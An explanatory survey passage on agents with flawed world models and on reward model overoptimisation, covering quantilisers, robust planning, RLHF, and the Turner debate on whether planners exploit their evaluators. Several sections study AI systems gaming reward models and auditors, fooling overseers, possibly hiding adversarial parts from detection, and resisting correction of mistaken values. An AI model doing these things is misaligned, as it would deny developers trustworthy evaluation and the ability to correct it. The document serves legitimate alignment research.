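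A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses and shifts it towards those that predicted its observations best. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that the usual guarantees assume *realizability*, which means the true environment is one of the hypotheses and has some probability from the start. But an agent smaller than its environment can't hold an exact model of it.

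Suppose half of a supplier's parts are faulty, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that 30% are faulty and that 60% are. It initially considers them equally likely, then inspects 100 parts and finds 50 faulty. This evidence favours 60% over 30% by about 800 to 1, so the agent becomes 99.9% sure of a false figure, and more data will make it surer.

With hypotheses of 40% and 60%, the agent never settles on either. Each faulty part multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each sound part divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 parts, the numbers of faulty and sound parts typically differ by about 100, which is enough to make the agent practically certain of one hypothesis. Later the difference reverses, and the agent becomes just as certain of the other. *Embedded Agency* notes that a lack of realizability can lead to this endless oscillation, as well as to arbitrarily bad estimates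 of averages and mistakes about what causes what.

A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, even if all its hypotheses are false. Each prediction is scored by −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The agent's total score never exceeds that of any hypothesis by more than ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's initial weight. For the undecided agent, this limit is 0.69 in total, however many parts it inspects. But even the best hypothesis may predict badly, and the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's choice of actions. The known results about how well AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, chooses its actions all assume realizability.

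An opponent can also make a prediction false by reacting to it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who maps the future route of a road while the builders read the map and deliberately build a different route. Similarly, a seller who studies a buyer's estimates before choosing what to bring to market can make those estimates wrong.

### Which false models can be fooled on average?

Some false models are easier to exploit than others. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, the economist Spiegler studies agents that fit a mistaken causal theory to unlimited data. The theory is a graph with an arrow from each supposed cause to its effect. The agent correctly measures how each variable depends on its supposed causes, then combines these measurements as if the graph were true. It observes one variable and estimates another.

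Spiegler proves that the agent's estimates are right on average, whatever the true probabilities are, if and only if the graph is *perfect*. In a perfect graph, an arrow connects any two variables that the agent treats as direct causes of a third. The estimates can therefore be wrong on average only if the agent overlooks a direct connection between two causes of the same thing.

In one of his examples, a firm can sponsor reviews of its products, half of which are good. In an honest review, a good product scores 1 and a bad one scores 0. Sponsorship adds a point. If sponsorship costs nothing, the firm's best strategy is to sponsor half of its bad products and none of its good ones. A quarter of the products then score 0, and all of these are bad. The rest score 1, and two thirds of these are good.

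| Consumer's theory | Estimated chance that a product scoring 0 is good | Estimated chance that a product scoring 1 is good | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Quality affects the review, which affects sponsorship | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Quality affects sponsorship, which alone affects the review | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| Quality and sponsorship affect the review independently | 0 | 3/4 | 9/16 |

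The consumer in the last row knows that firms sponsor a quarter of all reviews, but doesn't realise that the sponsored products are the bad ones. This mistake raises the firm's average reputation by 1/16, the most it can gain from such a consumer. The consumer in the second row, who thinks sponsorship has no effect on reviews, isn't fooled. So adding a true causal link to a false theory can make an agent easier to exploit.

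However, being right on average gives only limited protection. The consumer in the third row has a perfect graph but rates the products backwards, and the errors cancel only over the whole market. A seller who offered this consumer only products scoring 0 could sell worthless goods as probably good ones, at least until the consumer refitted the theory to the new mix. The seller who has noticed F exploits the buying agent in this way.

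Spiegler also shows that the average bias disappears for every graph if the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. In his model of monetary policy, a central bank can gain from the public's false theory only by varying its policy at random, which hides the connection between its actions and economic output.

### Shorter rollouts

Few agents can check whether their causal model has the right form, so engineers have looked for defences that need less knowledge. One is to rely on the world model for only a few steps at a time. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a 2019 method, starts each imagined rollout from a state in the real data and keeps the rollout short. Like replanning, this leaves errors few steps to accumulate.

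Short rollouts restrict the possibilities an agent can consider. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on self-driving cars, classifies them among the methods that keep an agent where its model is reliable and so give up any improvement outside that region. Short rollouts also limit only errors that accumulate. The buying agent's error occurs in a single step, so even a one-step rollout can contain it.

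### Disagreement as a warning

An agent can also train several models, together called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. The models start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to diverge where data are thin. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' predictions, averaged over the numbers that describe the next state. If five models predict payoffs of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the standard deviation is 0.6. If they predict 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, it is 5.7, although the average is still 10.

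The spread of the models' predictions can't reveal an error that all the models share. If model k's error is b + vₖ, where b is common to all the models and vₖ is specific to model k, the standard deviation of their predictions depends only on the vₖ, because adding the same b to every prediction doesn't change the spread. The buying agent's training data were misleading about items with F, so every model trained on that data would probably overvalue those items. The standard deviation would then be small for exactly the items that the seller brings.

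Training models separately may not be enough to keep them from sharing an error. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge rings of stones just as KataGo does, so a vote among the three would have rated the doomed stones as safe. A different architecture helps only if it removes the shared error, and transformers did not remove it.

### A penalty for uncertainty

Once an agent has a measure of uncertainty, u, it can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

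penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two well-known versions, both for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. MOPO uses disagreement within an ensemble as u. MOReL cuts off an imagined rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold, which confines planning to familiar situations.

In the mug example, the robot's model values throwing at 0.94 and carrying at 0.90. Suppose u is 0.3 for throwing and 0 for carrying, and λ is 0.5. Throwing is then penalized by 0.15 and scores 0.79, so the robot carries the mug. Throwing is truly worth −0.2, so the penalty is far smaller than the model's error of 1.14, but it is enough because it exceeds the 0.04 difference between the two options. If the model had valued throwing at more than 0.15 above carrying, the same penalty would have failed.

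If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's overestimate, the penalised value is never higher than the true value, so the agent never does worse than it expected. But a λ large enough to ensure this also rules out good unfamiliar options. If u is 0 wherever the models share an error, no value of λ corrects for that error.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

Instead of penalising one model's predictions, an agent can keep a set of candidate models and choose the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

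choose π to maximise the minimum of J_T(π) over all models T in the set

Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility* when the set contains probability distributions that a decision-maker can't choose between. A *robust Markov decision process* applies the rule to planning. Each action in each state has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the planner assumes the worst ones in that set.

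Suppose the robot can't decide between three models of how its throws land. The rewards are still 1 for a safe landing and −5 for a broken mug.

| Model | Probability | Value of carrying | Value of throwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws always land safely | 60% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Throws land safely 99% of the time | 30% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Throws land safely 95% of the time | 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Expected value | | 0.90 | 0.95 |
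| Worst case | | 0.90 | 0.70 |

An expected-value planner throws, while a worst-case planner carries. Compared with throwing, carrying loses 0.10 if the first model is true and gains 0.20 if the third is. Worst-case planning also doesn't require the probabilities in the second column, which the robot may have no good way to choose.

The guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set. If throws really land safely 80% of the time, the true model is outside the set, but the worst-case planner still does well because it carries the mug, which earns 0.90, while throwing loses 0.20. But suppose the floor is wet and a robot carrying a mug slips and breaks it half the time. Carrying is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5) = −1.8. The planner still carries the mug, since carrying is worth 0.90 in every model it considered, while a planner that threw the mug would probably have avoided this loss.

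Adding a wet-floor model to the set would fix this case but not others. If the set includes a disaster for every action, all actions have the same worst case and the rule no longer favours any of them. In *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) notes that the same limit applies to errors in the reward, since no strategy can guarantee good performance if the hidden part of the reward could be anything.

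*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends worst-case reasoning to agents that learn. A hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that the floor is dry but not who else is in the kitchen. The agent assumes the worst about everything left open. Allowing partial descriptions makes realizability much easier to satisfy, because an agent far smaller than the world can hold a true partial description of it. The agent still needs at least one such description to be true, and a description that leaves too much open guarantees very little.

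### Optimising less

All these defences require some idea of where the model might be wrong. A *quantiliser* needs only a *base distribution*, a way of choosing actions that is known to be reasonably safe, such as imitating people. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1 it follows the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

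A quantiliser takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

This holds whichever actions cause the loss, so the agent doesn't have to find them. Suppose ten of the 1,000 items in a catalogue have F. The agent's model rates these ten as the best buys, but the agent would lose 10 by buying any of them. An agent that buys at random loses 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 on average. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks from the top 100 items, so it has a 10% chance of buying one with F and loses 1 on average, which is exactly the bound. With q = 0.01, it picks only from the ten items with F and loses 10, the same as a maximiser.

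*Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. It asks how the agent is supposed to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. The answer strongly affects the value the agent can guarantee. Suppose the estimated values of actions in the base distribution follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average hidden cost is 0.1. The guaranteed value is then the average estimate of the top fraction q of actions, minus 0.1/q.

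| q | Average estimated value | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

Someone who underestimated the hidden cost would choose too small a q and lose the protection.

Taylor proved that if the agent knows only the average hidden harm of the base distribution, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. Carey shows that the proof needs a limit on how much better an action can be than estimated. Without that limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the agent instead knows a limit on how much worse an action can be than estimated, either pure imitation or pure maximising has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

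Carey also tested quantilisers in three games with a flawed reward. In one, the agent had to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward but was rewarded for leaning. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In all three games, the quantilisers achieved more of the true goal than the maximisers did. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did clearly better in the hopping game, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two, including the only game with a theoretical guarantee. These experiments tested errors in the reward, not the world model, but the bound applies to both.

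The bound becomes useless over a long task if the quantiliser chooses afresh at each step. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution. Choosing a whole policy once, at the start, avoids this but requires a base distribution over policies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that quantilisers probably aren't worth using, because they restrict planning everywhere, including where the model is accurate.

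### Repairing the model instead

Caution does not correct the errors in a world model, and may even preserve them, because a cautious agent avoids situations it could learn from. Three projects from 2026 try to correct the model, each using a different source of information.

RENEW uses human judgement. People may not know how to solve a task, but they easily notice when an object passes through a wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore propose showing a person two short imagined sequences and asking which is more realistic. It matters that the question isn't which one is better at the task. In a maze, a person might prefer the sequence that reaches the goal sooner by cutting through a wall, which would reinforce the error. Training then adjusts the model so that the realistic sequence becomes more likely, using

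probability of preferring sequence A = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence. To save labels, RENEW mostly asks about states where an ensemble disagrees.

Each answer carries little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 targeted comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Questions about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, targeted questions improved the model, while random ones made it slightly worse.

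In these tests, a program that knew the true rules answered all the questions in place of a person. The main results measure prediction error, not whether plans improved. Choosing questions by disagreement also steers them away from errors that the whole ensemble shares, so a person may never be shown an error they would spot at once.

Recordings of competent driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them learns little about what follows a bad decision. SAFER therefore uses other drivers' mistakes. Qu and colleagues had partly trained agents drive in a simulator and disturbed their driving with scripted errors. An expert, which in the CARLA simulator was also a trained agent, labelled every state with the action it would have taken and how good the situation was.

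The planner subtracts a limited penalty for predicted collision risk from each manoeuvre's predicted return, and training ensures that braking harder never raises the predicted risk. The model continues to learn from the planner's own driving. On standard CARLA routes, SAFER completed 95% of the route on average, more than any method Qu and colleagues compared it with. It also had the highest reward in a second simulator, in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. The planner saw an idealised view from above, which a real car doesn't have. From the staged failures, the model can learn only about the kinds of mistakes that somebody staged or that weak drivers made.

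RECON, the method in "Beyond Conservatism", collects new experience. It has two policies that share one world model and learn to imitate an expert. The main policy is penalised for uncertainty. The explorer is rewarded for it, but only in states from which the model predicts the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in short bursts. After training, RECON uses only the main policy.

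Chen and colleagues compared RECON with a method with the same cautious main policy but no explorer. RECON raised success in a maze called PointMaze from 41% to 100%, and the score on a simulated running task from 421 to 594. The difference was often larger under disturbances that neither method had trained on. When the controls were delayed, success in turning off a tap rose from 5% to 85%. But RECON did slightly worse on pressing a handle (70% instead of 75%), and its advantage disappeared in some disturbance tests. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

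Exploring every uncertain state worked less well, especially in the running task and PointMaze, because many unfamiliar states are irrelevant. RECON avoids this by using its own model to judge whether recovery is possible, so an error in the model could also misdirect exploration. Such a mistake wastes a few steps in a simulator, but a real car might not recover from it.

### Can an opponent exploit caution?

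An opponent who can't make a bad option look good may still be able to make a good one look uncertain. Suppose an item is worth 100 and costs 95, and the buying agent subtracts 8 from its estimate for any item with an unfamiliar label. If a rival buyer puts unfamiliar labels on the best items, the agent values them at 92 and declines to buy. The rival then buys them and gains 5 on each. Over a thousand items the agent misses 5,000. This loss is limited, since the agent never pays more than an item is worth, whereas without the penalty the informed seller could take 10,000.

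How serious the problem is depends on what the agent does instead. Declining to buy is usually harmless, but if a car stops whenever it sees something unfamiliar, anyone with a strange object can stop it, possibly on a motorway.

Worst-case planners are especially easy to manipulate because they ignore how likely a model is. Suppose someone persuades the robot to add the wet-floor model to its set when the floor is dry. The worst case for carrying falls from 0.90 to −1.8, so the robot throws the mug. An expected-value planner that gave the wet floor a probability of 1 in 1,000 would lower its estimate for carrying by only 0.003. Quantilisers can also be manipulated if an opponent can influence the base distribution. If a seller adds 100 items with F to the catalogue, the share of items with F rises from 1% to 10%, and the quantiliser with q = 0.1 then buys only those items. A base distribution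 built from trusted records of past purchases would prevent this.

An agent can also model the opponent. *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) separates the fixed rules of the environment from the opponent's behaviour, which the agent estimates by counting the opponent's past actions in each state. In a coin-collecting game, this planner did better than agents that learned without a model, including one that also tracked the opponent. The method requires the agent to see each of the opponent's actions afterwards, and a long record makes the agent slow to react when the opponent's behaviour changes. If 10 of a seller's first 1,000 items had F and the next 20 all do, the estimated chance that the next item has F rises only from about 1% to 3%.

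Random checks are a cruder defence, but neither an opponent nor a shared error can easily defeat them. Suppose the buying agent has an independent appraiser value one in 50 purchases, chosen at random. Against a seller who brings only items with F, the agent would make about 50 purchases before the first check and lose about 500, instead of the 10,000 it would lose over a thousand sales without checks. The seller can't avoid the checks by making items look familiar, and the agent doesn't need to suspect F in advance. However, the appraiser must not share the agent's error, and the agent must be able to afford the losses before the first check.

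## What happens when one AI is optimised against another's judgement?

An independent appraiser protects the buying agent as long as the agent has no reason to please the appraiser. Suppose the agent's developers train it to make purchases that the appraiser rates highly, and the appraiser is a learned model that overrates anything in an old wooden box. Training rewards an overrated purchase just as much as a good one, so the agent gradually learns to buy things in old wooden boxes, even if it doesn't know that the appraiser is wrong.

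Many methods for aligning AI (getting it to do what its developers intend) pair a *main system*, which acts in the world, with a *helper* that scores or checks what it does. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of responses and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model, which is faster and cheaper than asking people. This training favours responses that the reward model overrates, much as a planner's search favours plans that its world model overrates.

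### Which alignment methods depend on a helper

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that took part in the Go attacks, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most alignment proposals share this weakness. Its best guess was that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit any machine learning system that does something non-trivial, which includes the helpers in these proposals. It also rated five kinds of proposal on how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so, though it called these ratings subjective.

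| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitator with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

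The main system has the strongest incentive to fool the helper AI when it is trained on the helper's score. *Scalable oversight* uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. It may stop the main system from fooling the person, but it fails if an output fools both the person and the helper.

An imitator trains only to match examples, so it gains nothing by misleading a judge, but its performance levels off at about human level. Amplification tries to go further by letting an imitator ask copies of itself questions. The imitator does best by avoiding questions that the copies would get wrong. However, it is well placed to find their weaknesses, which are also its own, and one bad answer can corrupt every answer that depends on it.

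Auditing tools inspect a finished system, which never trains on their results. But a developer who has spent a lot of money on a model will probably adjust the training and try again if the model fails an audit. After enough attempts, a model may pass because the audit missed its flaw.

FAR.AI prefers alignment methods that still work when a helper has weaknesses. It suggests keeping auditing tools separate from training and using several very different helpers, so that at least one is likely to flag a problem. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

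### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring the damage directly would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label which response in a pair was better, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

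Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. With both methods, true quality rose at first and then fell, even as the small reward model's score kept rising. They call this *overoptimisation*.

They measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is larger the more the two policies differ in the probabilities they give to responses. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed

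best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n sampling then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 148 responses. Picking from 22,000 responses reduces the gain to 0.75, and picking from about 24 million reduces it to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

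Random error alone probably can't explain the fall. If the small reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the optimiser's curse would shrink the gains, but responses with higher scores would still be better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the reward model makes other kinds of error, such as systematic ones.

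Larger reward models and more training data raised peak true quality. The language model's size mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between its predicted and true scores was also about the same, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model more. Both models are small by current standards, and neither was likely to reason about how the reward model works.

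Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve true quality at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Can people correct the helper in time?

In the discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that RLHF needs a robust reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery, so the language model learns to flatter. When people compare the next batch of responses, they mark down the flattery, and the reward model learns from their judgements. It therefore only has to be right about the responses that the current language model tends to give. A less robust reward model would then mainly mean that developers need more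 human feedback. Greenblatt expected the amount to stay manageable, because larger models seem to learn from fewer examples and companies have a commercial reason to reduce the number further.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, the first author of the study of humanoid robots, agreed that the process could work in principle but doubted that the amount of feedback would stay manageable, because that depends on how well each correction generalises. Suppose an exploit is a combination of 20 features, each present or absent. A reward model that learns the value of each feature might need about 20 corrections. One that learns only about the exact combinations people have rated poorly could need up to about a million. KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training looked more like the second case, because KataGo learned to resist particular arrangements of stones but not rings in general.

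Gleave also expected developers to need more feedback as they aim for superhuman performance. He thinks RLHF takes little training now because it mostly brings out abilities the model already learned from text. Teaching new abilities would take far more, and people couldn't supply fresh judgements fast enough to stop the model from exploiting the helper. Greenblatt replied that predicting what people write may require more ability than the writers have. If so, bringing out existing abilities could be enough to reach superhuman performance.

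Greenblatt and Gleave disagree most about work that people can't judge. Greenblatt's process relies on a person recognising each exploit, which nobody can do reliably for, say, a program too long and intricate to check. Greenblatt thinks his argument extends to debate and similar methods. Gleave thinks it fails in this setting, although it might hold if the helper copied human judgement where that is reliable and answered "I don't know" elsewhere. That may be easier than judging every case correctly, but even recognising bad cases can be hard, as the failure of the novelty scores on the Wall task showed.

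Greenblatt and Gleave also disagree about how much harm an exploit does before someone corrects it. Greenblatt expects a model that exploits its reward model to be less useful but not dangerous. Even a simple model can cause such failures, so they should appear early, and companies would want to fix them. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could create a part of the model that works against its developers' interests. Later training might remove that part or teach it to avoid detection.

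Greenblatt added that developers could drop the reward model by using *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. Gleave suspected that this would only hide the problem. Rafailov and colleagues later supported him in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

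### Four rounds of fresh feedback

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the kind of repeated correction that Greenblatt describes. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each of four rounds, the large reward model compared new responses for 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new small reward model and optimised the language model against it.

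The small reward model's scores came closer to the true scores with each round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from the original. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances if each round restarted from the original language model. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and every design tested still showed a little overoptimisation after four.

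So fresh feedback corrects much of the problem, as Greenblatt expected. But the judge in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the main system can fool the people giving the feedback.

Restarting mattered a great deal. When each round instead continued from the previous round's language model, a model that overoptimised in the second round never recovered, and its average true quality didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. Blending the original model with the latest one gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs. FAR.AI had proposed something similar to restarting, in which developers return the main system to an earlier version whenever they update the helper. But the main system then loses what it learned in between.

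This failure to recover counts against the idea that an exploit is always harmless once the reward model has been corrected. It doesn't confirm Gleave's fear of a hidden part that works against its developers. Wolf and colleagues blame the long training, which made the model's responses less varied and left little variety for later rounds to use.

### How much more feedback?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true quality reached at any sample size.

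The peak grew very slowly with the amount of data. For the smallest reward model, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The constant in the fitted curve changes the exact figure, and a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well. But even on that curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the number of comparisons by the same factor.

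This looks like the steep rise in the data needed that Gleave feared, but exploitation isn't the only reason for it. Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which the true qualities of responses are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many such responses improves only slowly as their number grows. Even a helper without blind spots would therefore need far more data for each further gain. The derivation also assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it, which rules out the generalisation that Greenblatt is counting on. However, Aouad and colleagues also tested trained reward models on new prompts, where the models could generalise, and the results still followed the same curve.

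The comparisons also came from a fixed set of responses by the original language model. Greenblatt's argument is about feedback on the model's behaviour after each round of training, which should reveal its latest exploits more efficiently. Nobody seems to have measured how the amount of feedback needed grows in that case.

The theory also indicates how far to optimise for a fixed set of M comparisons. The KL divergence should grow roughly with ln M, so having 500 times as many comparisons justifies increasing it by only about 6. Stopping earlier wastes some of the data, and going further risks overoptimisation.

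### Does a planner attack its own values?

A planning agent also has its own evaluator, which scores the futures its world model predicts. Researchers disagree about whether the agent's planner will exploit that evaluator too.

People who expect a planner to exploit its evaluator's errors point out that the planner's job is to find high-scoring plans. Suppose developers want an agent to make diamonds, but its evaluator also counts imitations as diamonds. The agent can make far more imitations than diamonds, so a wide enough search will select a plan to make imitations. On this view, the evaluator has to be robust to every plan the planner can come up with.

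Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, accepts this for an agent whose goal is to maximise an evaluator's score, but he regards that as a bad design. He compares two children, one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard and one who wants to work hard. As they become cleverer, the first child gains from any trick that would mislead his mother, while the second has no use for such tricks. An agent that cares about diamonds uses its evaluator to choose between plans, but its goal is diamonds rather than a high score. If it knows that its evaluator makes mistakes, it can avoid searches that are likely to turn up misleading plans, just as a person who wants a good investment wouldn't ask a salesman for the most convincing pitch he can devise.

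Others who share this view add that training affects which plans an agent thinks of at all. An agent that earned its rewards by making real diamonds has learned to think about mining and manufacturing. Making imitations takes different steps, which it had no reason to consider during training. Critics reply that an intelligent agent also considers plans unlike any it has tried. For example, a person who values saving lives might decide to upload dying people's minds to computers, even though they were never praised for anything similar.

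The two sides have different designs in mind. The pessimists assume a planner that considers a wide range of plans and picks the highest-scoring one. Turner assumes an agent that considers fewer plans, guided by what it learned in training, and can reason about its own fallibility. In one online exchange, two commentators on opposite sides agreed that an agent that weighs every possible future by its score needs an evaluator without exploitable errors. They disagreed about agents in which the evaluator trains a separate policy that proposes the actions. One argued that if the evaluator overrates blue diamonds, the policy will learn to favour blue and may paint diamonds blue when it finds a bucket of paint. The other replied that the policy would only repeat the kinds of behaviour that had earned rewards.

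Experiments with simpler systems support part of Turner's case. Dream-MPC, which searches briefly from a trained policy's suggestions, showed little sign of exploitation, unlike the long searches on the Wall task. But an agent that starts from sensible proposals can still exploit its evaluator if it chooses from too many of them. Best-of-n sampling considers only responses that the original language model would write, yet true quality still fell when n was large. None of these systems could reflect on its evaluator's weaknesses, so the experiments don't test whether an agent with that ability would avoid exploiting them.

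Reflection also helps only with errors the agent would regard as errors. A buying agent that cares about real worth would want to know that it overvalues items with F. But if an agent's values count imitation diamonds as diamonds, it has no reason to avoid making them and may resist correction. Turner's critics therefore think he has moved the problem to an earlier stage. An agent may come to value pictures of diamonds if people reward it for holding one up to the camera because they can't see the trick.

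Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect, since an agent with slightly wrong values won't search for their worst flaw. He estimated about a 95% chance that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner. His critics answer that wrong values can do as much damage as a wrong evaluator, because the agent pursues them just as hard. They add that an evaluator needs to withstand only the agent it judges, and that it could examine the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan. Under Turner's design, the agent wouldn't exploit the evaluator while planning, but its developers would still need a reliable judge during training to give it the right values.
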